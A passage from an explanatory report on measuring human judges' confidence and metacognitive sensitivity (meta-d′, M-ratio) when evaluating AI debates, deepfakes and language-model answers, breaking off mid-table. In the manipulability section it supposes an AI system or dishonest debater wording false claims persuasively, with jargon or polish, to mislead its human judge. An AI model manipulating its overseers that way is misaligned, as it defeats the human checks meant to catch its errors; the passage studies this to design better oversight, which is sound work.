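Her average confidence is 91%, so she is overconfident by 11 points. She is "95% sure" of 92% of her correct judgements and 74% of her errors. Her M-ratio is still 1, because a d′ of 1.68 allows no larger gap between those two percentages when she gives the high rating so readily.

An underconfident judge can have a low M-ratio. Suppose another judge with the same d′ says "80% sure" for 30% of her right verdicts and 12% of her wrong ones, and "60% sure" for all her other verdicts. Her average confidence is 65%, 15 points below her accuracy, and her M-ratio is 0.57.

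Overconfidence and low meta-d′ also don't always occur together in real people. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, studied two online samples of 381 and 417 Americans. In each of 60 trials, participants decided which of two flickering patches had more dots and rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 71% of the time. Participants also answered questionnaires about politics. Those with more dogmatic and intolerant political views had lower meta-d′ but were not significantly more overconfident. Overconfidence was higher in more conservative people, without a significant drop in meta-d′. Both patterns appeared in both samples, although each accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people.

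Bias does affect the M-ratio in practice, but the small effect that Rahnev measured would raise an overconfident judge's score. In the extreme case, a judge calls every verdict certain, so her ratings contain no information. If a researcher adds 0.5 to every count on a two-level scale, as many do to avoid zeros, the judge's M-ratio is about 1. The added counts put equal numbers of low ratings among her right and wrong verdicts. An ideal observer who almost never gives a low rating produces the same pattern, because she gives one only when the evidence is almost exactly at her criterion, where she is right about half the time.

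A few careless ratings can lower the estimated M-ratio when a judge almost always gives the same rating. Suppose an ideal observer with 320 right verdicts and 80 wrong ones gives only eight low ratings, four to right verdicts and four to wrong ones. She then presses the "low" key by accident on ten more verdicts, eight of them right. Her M-ratio falls from about 1 to 0.53. If she had been highly confident in 62.5% of her right verdicts, ten such slips would have lowered it only to 0.98. Slips have a larger effect when low ratings are rare because they can outnumber the low ratings she intended. Rollwage and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the same rating more than 90% of the time. Their rule would exclude this judge but narrowly keep the one who said "95% sure" on 89% of her verdicts.

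### Poor introspection

Of the three diagnoses, poor introspection is the closest to what the M-ratio measures. A judge with little sense of how good her grounds were will give confidence ratings that make little use of the evidence behind her verdicts. Her M-ratio will be low as a result, but other faults also lower the ratio.

Fleming and Lau warn that meta-d′ cannot distinguish noise in the evidence behind a rating from confidence criteria that shift from one decision to the next. The reason is simple. A judge gives a high rating when

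evidence − confidence criterion > 0

Random error of a given size has the same effect on the difference between a judge's sense of the evidence and her threshold for a rating, whichever of the two it affects. One judge's sense of the evidence may become less precise after each verdict, while another keeps changing how much evidence she requires for a confidence rating of 4. They can have identical M-ratios, even though the second judge's problem is with the rating scale and she may accurately sense how strong her evidence is.

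A judge may also base her confidence only on the evidence for the answer she chose. In a debate, she would compare the two cases to pick a winner, then rate her confidence by the strength of the winner's case, ignoring the loser's. We can model this by giving each side a separate evidence value, with equal noise in both. The judge picks the side with the higher value, and her confidence depends on that value alone.

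The table shows how these faults affect an unbiased judge with a d′ of 2. Without any fault, she is highly confident when her evidence lies more than one standard deviation from her criterion. For the judge who neglects the losing side, the threshold for high confidence is set so that she is highly confident in about the same share of her right verdicts as the faultless judge.

| Fault | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | M-ratio |
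|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 14% | 1.00 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1, in the evidence for the rating or in the confidence criteria | 58% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Confidence based only on evidence for the chosen side | 59% | 34% | 0.53 |
| Random ratings on 44% of verdicts | 55% | 30% | 0.53 |

All these judges are right 84% of the time, and the ratio can't show which fault each of the last three has. Clearer definitions of the rating levels might help a judge with shifting criteria. Shorter sessions might help one who has stopped paying attention, and a reminder to reconsider the losing case might help one who neglects it. Katyal and Fleming list several stages at which forming confidence can go wrong, including the last, where a person turns a private sense of confidence into a report.

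There is some evidence that people neglect evidence against their choice. In their review *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains* (2024), Fischer and Fleming describe a 2020 experiment by Rollwage's group in which high confidence in a decision strengthened people's use of later evidence that supported it and abolished their use of later evidence against it. The group's 2018 study, which compared three models of how people revise their confidence, suggests a slightly different fault. The model that best explained the differences between more and less radical people adds a fixed amount of evidence to whichever option a person has chosen, though it did only modestly better than the next-best model in both samples. The distinction matters for the M-ratio because, in the signal detection model, a fixed boost is equivalent to lower confidence criteria. It would therefore not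 reduce meta-d′ unless it pushed nearly every rating to the top of the scale. Neglecting the evidence against the choice would roughly halve meta-d′, as the table shows.

Even a judge with perfect access to her own impressions can have a low M-ratio. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who hallucinates a target in a visual experiment. The target looks vivid, so she reasonably reports high confidence, and the experimenter records a confident error. A judge of AI outputs might similarly think she recognises an invented quotation because it sounds just like its supposed author. Her confidence would accurately reflect a strong but mistaken impression.

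A researcher needs a measure other than confidence to find out whether someone's impression has changed. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and rate their confidence as high or low. On some trials, participants instead reproduced the line's length by adjusting another line with a mouse. Different groups faced different sources of bias. One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, which created the Müller-Lyer illusion and made the lines look longer or shorter than they were. Another group lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other. For a third group, one of the two answers was correct three times as often as the other.

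In the analysis of 204 people across two experiments, all three manipulations shifted both decisions and confidence. Only the illusion changed the lengths people reproduced, so their confidence had moved with the penalties even though the lines looked the same to them. The penalties gave no information about which answer was right, so this change in confidence was not a sensible response to evidence. A debate judge who loses more for accepting a false claim than for rejecting a true one might likewise report confidence that partly reflects the penalty.

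### Manipulability

False impressions also make the third diagnosis plausible. If an AI system words a false claim so that it feels obviously true, the judge will be wrong and confident, which lowers meta-d′. But presentation can mislead a judge in other ways. The next table uses the same unbiased judge, who has a d′ of 2 and high confidence when her evidence is more than one standard deviation from her criterion. Only the evidence that reaches her changes.

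| Effect of persuasive presentation | Accuracy | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Confident errors per 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Halves the strength of all the evidence | 69% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Makes every output look better by one standard deviation | 74% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Reverses the evidence on 15% of outputs | 74% | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 9 |
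| Reverses the evidence on 15% of outputs and doubles its strength there | 72% | 1.16 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 15 |

If the AI system fills each answer with jargon, correct and flawed outputs might look more alike, which would weaken the judge's evidence. Her two bell curves then move closer together, and her d′ falls to 1. Her verdicts and ratings still use the same evidence, so her M-ratio stays at 1, but her confident errors nearly triple.

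A polished style might instead make correct and flawed outputs look better by the same amount. The curves stay as far apart as before, so d′ is still 2, but the judge now accepts half of the flawed outputs, up from 16%. Of the three measures, only her criterion changes, moving from zero to −1. Meta-d′ stays the same because the fit allows for shifted criteria.

The Müller-Lyer illusion works in much the same way, since it makes all the lines look longer or all look shorter. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found moderate evidence that the M-ratio was the same for both directions of the illusion. But the group who saw the illusion never judged lines without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the illusion lowered the ratio. When one answer was correct more often than the other, the M-ratio differed between the two directions of bias in the first experiment, but there was only weak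 evidence of a difference in the second. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

When presentation reverses the evidence, a flawed output looks like a typical correct one, or a correct output looks like a typical flawed one. If this happens on 15% of outputs, the judge's accuracy falls to 74%, the same as when every output looks better. This time her M-ratio also falls, to 0.72, but it is still well above the cut-off of 0.4. More reversals would lower it only a little further. If the evidence were reversed on 40% of outputs, her d′ would be only 0.34, but her M-ratio would be 0.61. Her M-ratio drops below 0.4 only if the misleading outputs are more convincing than the others, as in the last row of the table.

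Manipulating a judge can therefore lower her M-ratio, but it does not always do so, and other things can lower it too. A judge with a d′ of 2 who gives random confidence ratings to a quarter of her verdicts also has an M-ratio of 0.72, though nobody has misled her and she makes only about four confident errors per 100 verdicts. Her M-ratio is lower than that of the judge whose evidence lost half its strength, even though that judge makes seven.

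Fischer and Fleming describe a study in which political decision-makers interpreted graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. When a graph broke convention by using higher bars for lower quantities, people drew less accurate conclusions, and their confidence was a less reliable guide to which conclusions were right. This resembles the case of reversed evidence, because someone who reads such a graph in the usual way gets a clear but wrong answer. However, lower accuracy by itself makes confidence less informative, so the finding doesn't establish that metacognitive efficiency fell.

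### Openness to correction and false news

A low M-ratio might still help identify vulnerable judges if people with poor metacognition are easier to mislead. This is possible, and there is evidence on the related question of whether such people are slower to correct themselves.

In 120 further decisions, Rollwage and colleagues showed participants more flickering dots between each decision and the confidence rating. People with a higher meta-d′ in the earlier task responded more to the new dots, becoming more confident if they had been right and less confident if they had been wrong. The standardised association was 0.10 in one sample and 0.18 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. More dogmatic people lowered their confidence less after errors, but their response to new evidence after right decisions was not significantly different.

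These associations are small, but sampling error in a meta-d′ based on 60 decisions would tend to make any true relationship look weaker. The results were much the same when the researchers included the people they had excluded for careless answers or for scoring outside the range of 60% to 85% correct. Another advantage of the study is that it used a dot-counting task, where few people have a political reason to prefer one answer.

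People who are open to correction may still be easy to manipulate, though. The new dots always favoured the right answer, so participants who responded to them might have been good at recognising their mistakes or simply willing to follow whatever came last. In a debate, a judge who followed whatever came last would improve when an honest debater spoke last and get worse when a dishonest one did. An experiment would have to include misleading evidence to tell the two kinds of participant apart.

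Said, Fischer and Anders (2021), in *Contested science*, had 354 people read short summaries of evidence about climate change and nanotechnology. After each summary, they said from memory which side the evidence supported and how certain they were. For climate change, average d′ was 1.52 and average meta-d′ was 1.07. For nanotechnology, the averages were 1.64 and 1.40. The researchers concluded that people with better metacognitive insight into their readings were less likely to become more extreme in their existing beliefs.

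The conclusion rests on uncertain individual scores, because each person read only four summaries about climate change and eight about nanotechnology. The researchers used a hierarchical model, which moves such scores strongly towards the group's average, and then split people at the mean. Because they used meta-d′ rather than the M-ratio, and meta-d′ correlated with d′ at about 0.4, people in the higher group had probably also understood the summaries better.

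Fischer and Fleming's review includes two more results in the same direction. In one study, climate sceptics had poorer insight into their performance on an unrelated perceptual task and were less likely to update their beliefs when new climate evidence contradicted them. In another, people with poorer insight into their knowledge of COVID-19 followed public-health advice less and were less willing to be vaccinated, even after controlling for the accuracy of their knowledge. Fischer and Fleming note that the effects in this research tend to be small.

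The closest test of the manipulability diagnosis comes from a study of false news. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) showed 500 Americans 70 true and 70 false headlines and asked them whether they believed each one and how confident they were, from 1 to 4. The average d′ was 1.82 and the average M-ratio was 0.86.

Republicans had a clearly lower d′ than Democrats, so they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Their M-ratio was not significantly different, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about six to one. The full set contained more false headlines that favoured Republicans, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 64 headlines balanced between the parties. Democrats still had the higher d′. Republicans had a slightly higher M-ratio, but this difference was not significant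 in a hierarchical model. If a low M-ratio were a good sign of being easily misled, Republicans should have had the lower ratio.

The study also found that the quarter of participants with the lowest d′ had a higher M-ratio than the quarter with the highest. But the M-ratio no longer varied significantly with d′ when the researchers calculated the two measures from separate halves of the headlines, as Guggenmos did in his analysis.

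Dobbs and colleagues conclude that people who mistake false news for true are aware that they might be wrong, but this overstates how aware people are of their individual errors. A judge with the average d′ and M-ratio who is highly confident in 60% of her right verdicts would also be highly confident in about 23% of her wrong ones, compared with 18% for an ideal observer. The headlines also varied in difficulty, which can inflate the M-ratio. Participants relied largely on what they already knew or believed, whereas a debate judge faces a system that can adapt its argument to her.

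Political differences in metacognition may depend on what people are judging. *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation* (Geers, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) used d′ and meta-d′ to study judgements of true and false political statements. According to Fischer and Fleming, Republicans in that study had less insight than Democrats when the information contradicted their political views. A judge could therefore have a good average M-ratio but poor insight into the claims that a manipulative debater would choose.

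Misinformation can also reduce metacognitive sensitivity without making anyone overconfident. *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* (Lisi, 2023) describes a study in which Germans judged statements about climate science or general science. Their confidence predicted accuracy less well for the climate statements, and Lisi takes this to suggest that misinformation makes it harder for people to tell when they are likely to be right. It might do so by making people surer of false beliefs or less sure of true ones. Fischer and Fleming think the second is more likely for climate change, because later work found that people lacked confidence in accurate knowledge. In that case, a team that assumed a low M-ratio meant overconfidence would make things worse by telling its judges to doubt themselves more.

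### Measurements that would separate the diagnoses

Overconfidence is the easiest of the three to check, because the researcher needs only the judge's stated probabilities and an answer key. A payment rule can encourage people to report their confidence honestly. Rollwage and colleagues based payment on the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so participants earned most when they were certain and right, or when they were wrong and had given the lowest possible confidence.

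To measure manipulability, a researcher has to vary the presentation and compare the verdicts. Each output needs a plain version and a persuasive version with the same content, and each judge should be randomly assigned one of them. Correct and flawed outputs both need persuasive versions, because otherwise the judge could learn that a persuasive style is a sign of error. The researcher compares accuracy, d′ and the criterion between the two versions. A lower d′ for the persuasive versions would suggest that the style hides the difference between good and bad outputs, while a lower criterion with the same d′ would suggest that it makes all outputs look better.

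This comparison needs less data than estimating an M-ratio. If a change in presentation cuts a judge's accuracy from 84% to 69%, as in the example of weakened evidence, 100 verdicts on each version would give an estimate of the drop with a standard error of about six points. That would usually be enough to detect a drop this large in a single judge, even though her M-ratio would be 1 for both versions.

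Separating the causes of poor introspection requires further tests. To check for false impressions, the researcher can ask the judge how she understood the evidence, such as what a cited study found, before she gives a verdict. Reproducing the line served the same purpose in the study by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues. If her account is wrong and her verdict follows from it, her confidence may have fairly reflected what she thought she had read. To test for neglect of contrary evidence, the researcher can ask some judges to write down the best point for the side they ruled against before they rate their confidence. If neglect was keeping the ratio low, it should rise.

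Careless ratings can also show up in response times. Rollwage and colleagues excluded people whose median time for a confidence rating was under 850 milliseconds. Including a few outputs with glaring errors would also help, because an attentive judge should reject them with high confidence. Fleming and Lau point to a model by Jang and colleagues that separates noise from shifting criteria. In this model, a person draws one sample of evidence for the decision and another for the confidence rating. The correlation between the samples measures how much evidence the two share, and a separate parameter measures how much the confidence criteria vary. The model was designed for free-recall memory experiments, and Fleming and Lau caution that its results need considerable interpretation. A researcher would therefore need to adapt it to two-way verdicts and check on simulated judges that it can distinguish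 the two causes.

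## Experiments on telling AI-made faces and videos from real ones

Meta-d′ suits judgements of whether a face or video is real or AI-made better than it suits most other judgements of AI outputs. Each item is either real or fake, and participants choose between those two answers. The researcher knows which answer is right because she either collected a genuine picture or generated a fake. A face takes only a few seconds to judge, so one person could easily make the 400 decisions that Guggenmos recommends for scoring individuals.

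Researchers have made little use of these advantages. They have often shown each person only 20 to 60 items and have scored the answers in many different ways. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies of deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and found the performance measures too varied for a proper comparison. Some measures combine the type 1 and type 2 judgements. In a study by Groh and colleagues, someone who correctly judged a video to be fake with 82% confidence received an accuracy score of 0.82. Two people who got every video right could therefore receive different accuracy scores just because one reported less confidence.

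People's low accuracy is a bigger obstacle, because it limits how informative even an ideal observer's confidence can be. For an unbiased ideal observer with a fine-grained confidence scale, the signal detection equations give:

| Accuracy | d′ | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 54% | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 57% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 62% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.76 |

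### Early studies

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from 50 photographs and 50 faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator of that time. Participants decided whether each face was AI-generated and rated their confidence. They were right 62% of the time, but their confidence was high and unrelated to their accuracy. An ideal observer with the same accuracy would have an AUROC2 of about 0.60, so participants could have had some insight into which of their answers were right, but they seem to have had little.

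Accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%, and was below 50% for one image in five. About 56 people judged each image, so chance is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 30%. Some images must have misled people, like the AI outputs in the earlier example of reversed evidence. Participants were about as confident on these images as on the easy ones.

Miller and colleagues (2023) found that misleading cues in a face could outweigh the useful ones. Their 124 participants judged White faces, and the average d′ was −0.49, meaning that they called AI faces human more often than real ones. According to PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023), a computer model could classify 94% of the faces correctly from people's ratings of 14 attributes, such as symmetry and attractiveness. The faces therefore contained useful information, but participants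 interpreted some of it backwards. Participants who made more errors also tended to be more confident, though this result compares different people rather than each person's confidence when right and when wrong.

A negative d′ can make the M-ratio look excellent. Suppose a judge reads every clue backwards and has a d′ of −0.49. The stronger the evidence seems to her, the more confident she is and the more likely she is to be wrong. If her ratings use all this evidence, her meta-d′ is also −0.49 and her M-ratio is 1.

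Other early work measured overconfidence. Köbis and colleagues titled a 2021 paper *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can*. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), a study of deepfake videos with sound, confidence averaged 77.6% and accuracy averaged 65.6%. In its summary of research on deepfake videos, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that people tend to be overconfident but that some studies find a modest positive link between confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence and a positive link can occur together, as they did among the doctors in Lakhlifi and colleagues' study.

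### People compared with AI detectors

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 AI detectors on two sets of videos. The first, DF40, is an existing benchmark based on YouTube videos, mostly of well-lit people facing the camera. For the second, CharadesDF, the researchers asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee, then swapped the faces with publicly available software. Half the videos in each set were real. One hundred people judged each set, with 60 videos per person.

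Participants rated each video on a five-point scale from "Definitely Authentic" to "Definitely a Deepfake". The researchers converted each rating to a probability. They took the side of the midpoint it fell on as the verdict and its distance from the midpoint as confidence, from 50% to 100%. Their main measure of insight was the gap between average confidence in right verdicts and in wrong ones. The last two columns of the table, which aren't from the study, show each gap converted into an AUROC2, assuming that confidence follows bell curves, and the AUROC2 of an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy.

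| Judges and videos | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC2 implied by the gap | Ideal AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, DF40 | 74.3% | 87.4% | 73.8% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Detectors, DF40 | 61.0% | 84.5% | 80.6% | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| People, CharadesDF | 78.4% | 90.1% | 76.7% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Detectors, CharadesDF | 53.7% | 81.5% | 79.8% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

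Postiglione and colleagues conclude that people have genuine insight into their verdicts and that the detectors have much less. People's confidence was more useful for finding errors, but the last two columns nearly match in every row, so the difference between people and detectors is about what their accuracy alone would produce. The conversion is rough. From the reported statistics, the researchers appear to have pooled everyone's verdicts, which would widen the gap somewhat because the more accurate people were also more confident.

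The near-match doesn't show that the participants had ideal metacognition either. They gave a single rating to express both their judgement and their confidence, so an M-ratio calculated from it would be close to 1 however much insight they had, as in the original version of Cacioli's paper. A separate question about confidence would have fixed this and required one more click per video.

By the usual definition, people in the study were overconfident on both sets. Their average confidence on DF40 was 84%, about 10 points above their accuracy, and on CharadesDF it was about 9 points above. These figures count "definitely" as 100%, which may be more than some participants meant. Postiglione and colleagues instead report that the least accurate quarter of people were slightly overconfident and everyone else was underconfident. Their results differ because their formula stretches confidence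 onto a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves accuracy unchanged, so someone who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time scores −0.25 despite being perfectly calibrated.

The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 0.128 for people on DF40 and 0.103 on CharadesDF, and the detectors had similar values. Both people and detectors were overconfident when they called a video real and underconfident when they called it fake. The study also gives Brier scores of 0.053 and 0.041 for people, but these can't be ordinary Brier scores. On DF40, 19% of individual ratings missed the truth by more than 0.7, which alone would make the score at least 0.093.

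Averaging several people's ratings reduced such large errors from 19% to 1.9% on DF40 and from 17% to 1.0% on CharadesDF. Most of the large errors that remained were fakes that people had taken for real. Including the detectors' ratings in the average eliminated the remaining large errors. A team that wants to catch confident errors may therefore do better by asking more judges than by studying one judge's confidence.

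Before the task, participants also rated their general ability to detect deepfakes. These ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.015 on DF40 and 0.062 on CharadesDF), even though the same people's ratings of individual videos were informative. A researcher who asked only the general question would have concluded that people cannot tell how well they are doing.

### Faces, voices and a d′ near zero

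In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, to judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them real. The AI faces came from Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and the AI voices were clones of real speakers. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. After each one, they chose "real" or "synthesized", then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used these responses to calculate AUROC2.

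| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Average d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| Average AUROC2 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| AUROC2 of an unbiased ideal observer with that d′ | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Ivory and colleagues conclude that people had some insight into their judgements of faces but poor insight into those of voices. The lower d′ for voices could account for the whole difference in AUROC2, because the ideal observer's AUROC2 (last row, not from the study) also falls by 0.11 from faces to voices. This is only a rough check, because Rahnev found that AUROC2 still depends strongly on performance even when it is divided by its ideal value.

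The AUROC2 of 0.48 for voices was significantly below chance, which would mean that people tended to be more confident when they were wrong. But their average confidence was significantly higher when they were right, by 0.09 points. Both results can be correct, because AUROC2 uses only the order of the ratings, while the averages also depend on their size. However, given how widely the ratings were spread, a difference of 0.09 points would normally go with an AUROC2 of about 0.53. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 0.48 is weak evidence that confidence in voice judgements was misleading.

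An M-ratio would not have settled the question. Participants' d′ for voices averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the values followed a bell curve, about a third of participants had a negative d′ and another tenth had one between zero and 0.1, where small changes in d′ cause very large changes in the ratio. With 20 real voices and 20 clones, the standard error of one person's d′ is about 0.40, nearly as large as the standard deviation across participants. Most of the variation was therefore probably luck, and each person's M-ratio would depend mainly on luck too.

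Fleming's hierarchical model doesn't remove the problem. It assumes a positive M-ratio, so anyone whose d′ is negative by chance must also have a negative meta-d′. Low insight is hard to tell from low ability in judges like these, because their confidence ratings would barely distinguish right decisions from wrong ones whether they had perfect access to their evidence or none.

The noise also weakens the evidence for the study's main finding, that skill with faces doesn't carry over to voices. The relationship between the two d′ scores narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and random error in both scores would have made any true relationship look weaker.

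### Insight that appears with ability

Dunn and colleagues compared how well super-recognisers and ordinary people could tell AI faces from photographs. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the ordinary group 50.7%, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces while super-recognizers have a subtle advantage* (Dolan, 2026). Confidence tracked accuracy only among the super-recognisers. However, the ordinary group had almost no real accuracy for confidence to track, and the differences between their scores were mostly luck, so this result doesn't show that super-recognisers have better insight.

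The same problem affects a training experiment with much larger gains. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had 45 people rate faces on six qualities that tend to differ between AI and real faces: AI faces are usually more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The researchers told participants which of about 100 training faces were AI-made but left them to work out how the qualities differed. The training targeted the overall impressions that people often misread, rather than flaws such as mismatched earrings.

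Participants took tests with new faces before and after the training. In one test, they picked the AI face out of three, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that average accuracy on this test rose from 40% to 80% and that every participant improved. The main experiment had no untrained group, but in a separate control study people took the tests twice, and the researchers concluded that practice did not explain the gains. MacLaurin (2026) reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that a team in Canada replicated the result, with accuracy rising by nearly 30% after less than an hour of training. All the AI faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3, and Dawel and colleagues don't yet know whether the training works for faces from other generators or how long its effects last.

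They also report that participants developed metacognitive insight, with appropriate confidence calibration "only after training". They don't say in the abstract how they measured calibration. In their account for general readers, they say participants became more confident in their correct judgements. That alone would not show insight, because confidence in wrong judgements could have risen too.

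Calibration can improve simply because accuracy rises to match confidence. If someone was 80% sure of every answer and the training raised her accuracy from 40% to 80%, she would go from being overconfident by 40 points to being perfectly calibrated, without learning anything about which of her answers were right.

A measure of sensitivity would have the opposite weakness, because it would rise with ability. The signal detection equations for a choice among three faces give an average d′ of about 0.23 before training and 1.65 after it. An ideal observer with these d′ values who judged single faces as real or AI-made would have an AUROC2 of 0.54 before training and 0.75 after it. The control study makes practice an unlikely cause of the higher accuracy, but it can't show whether people's insight improved by more than their accuracy did.

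Researchers could test whether training improves metacognitive sensitivity by randomly assigning people to training or no training, then giving the trained group harder faces so that both groups are right about 75% of the time. Each person would judge one face at a time and give a separate confidence rating. Both groups' d′ would then be well above zero and roughly equal, so a higher meta-d′ in the trained group would suggest a real improvement. The easy and hard sets would each need to be fairly uniform in difficulty, since a wider mix in one set could produce the same result.

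## Experiments on judging AI answers and work done with AI

People who sort faces into real and fake rely only on their own impressions, whereas people who use a language model also read its explanation, and many adopt its answer as their own. These users' accuracy therefore depends partly on the model, which makes it harder to say what their confidence should track. Researchers in this area have mostly measured calibration, average confidence or the area under a curve, rather than meta-d′.

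### Rating a language model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's confidence, which participants didn't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to the word "true".

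The participants' estimates are type 1 judgements, because they concern the AI's answers and not the participants' own verdicts. The study's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct AI answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It therefore measures the same ability as d′ and is not AUROC2, although the calculation is similar. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between the mean estimate in each band and the share of answers in that band that were correct.

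For the default explanations, the results were:

| Model | Calibration error, model's confidence | Calibration error, people's estimates | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration between the models and people the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, where people thought the models were much more accurate than they were. It nearly disappeared for trivia, though GPT-4o's confidence was somewhat too low and people's estimates were too high. The discrimination gap was wide for all three models.

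If the estimates for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32 to 0.37. Someone who used such estimates to judge answers "correct" or "incorrect" would be right only 56% or 57% of the time if half the answers were correct. A rule based on the model's own confidence would be right 68% to 71% of the time. With a d′ that low, even an ideal observer's confidence in those verdicts would have an AUROC2 of about 0.56.

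The comparison may be slightly unfair to people. The paper's AUC formula gives no credit when a correct and an incorrect answer get the same estimate, while the usual method gives half credit. If the researchers calculated AUC that way, participants who favoured round numbers would have lost credit for ties, while the models would not, because their probabilities were finely graded.

The choice of questions also affects the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions that spread each model's confidence over a wide range, so they included more of the difficult ones. GPT-4o answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who knew the model well and expected it to be right 85% of the time would have looked overconfident by 22 percentage points. PaLM2's users had the largest calibration error, but the choice of questions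 can't explain it, because PaLM2 was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, well below its usual accuracy, so participants had some sense of which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers on that subject.

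### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants' estimates were lowest for answers with no explanation, higher for those with short explanations and highest for those with long ones.

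The extra text didn't help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference. Both values are below the 0.59 and 0.60 for default explanations, probably because participants took notice of the phrases "sure" and "not sure", which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answers were correct. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers selected only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own confidence.

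A longer answer, like one in a polished style, lowers a reviewer's criterion for judging it correct but leaves her d′ about the same, so her M-ratio needn't change.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* asked people for their confidence in their own verdicts, which is a type 2 judgement.

 

Participants in that 2023 study checked claims with no help, with retrieved passages, with AI explanations or with both. Those who had help reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The researchers describe the confidence in wrong judgements as overconfidence, but that figure alone doesn't establish it, because even a perfectly calibrated judge can be that confident in her errors. Participants who saw only AI explanations were less confident than those who saw only retrieved passages, whether they were right or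 wrong, which suggests a difference in bias more than in sensitivity.

### Solving logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied people who used an AI to produce answers, rather than people who rated an AI's answers, in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. The journal version appeared in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In Study 1, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Study 2 repeated this with 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked without AI, with a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate.

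| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
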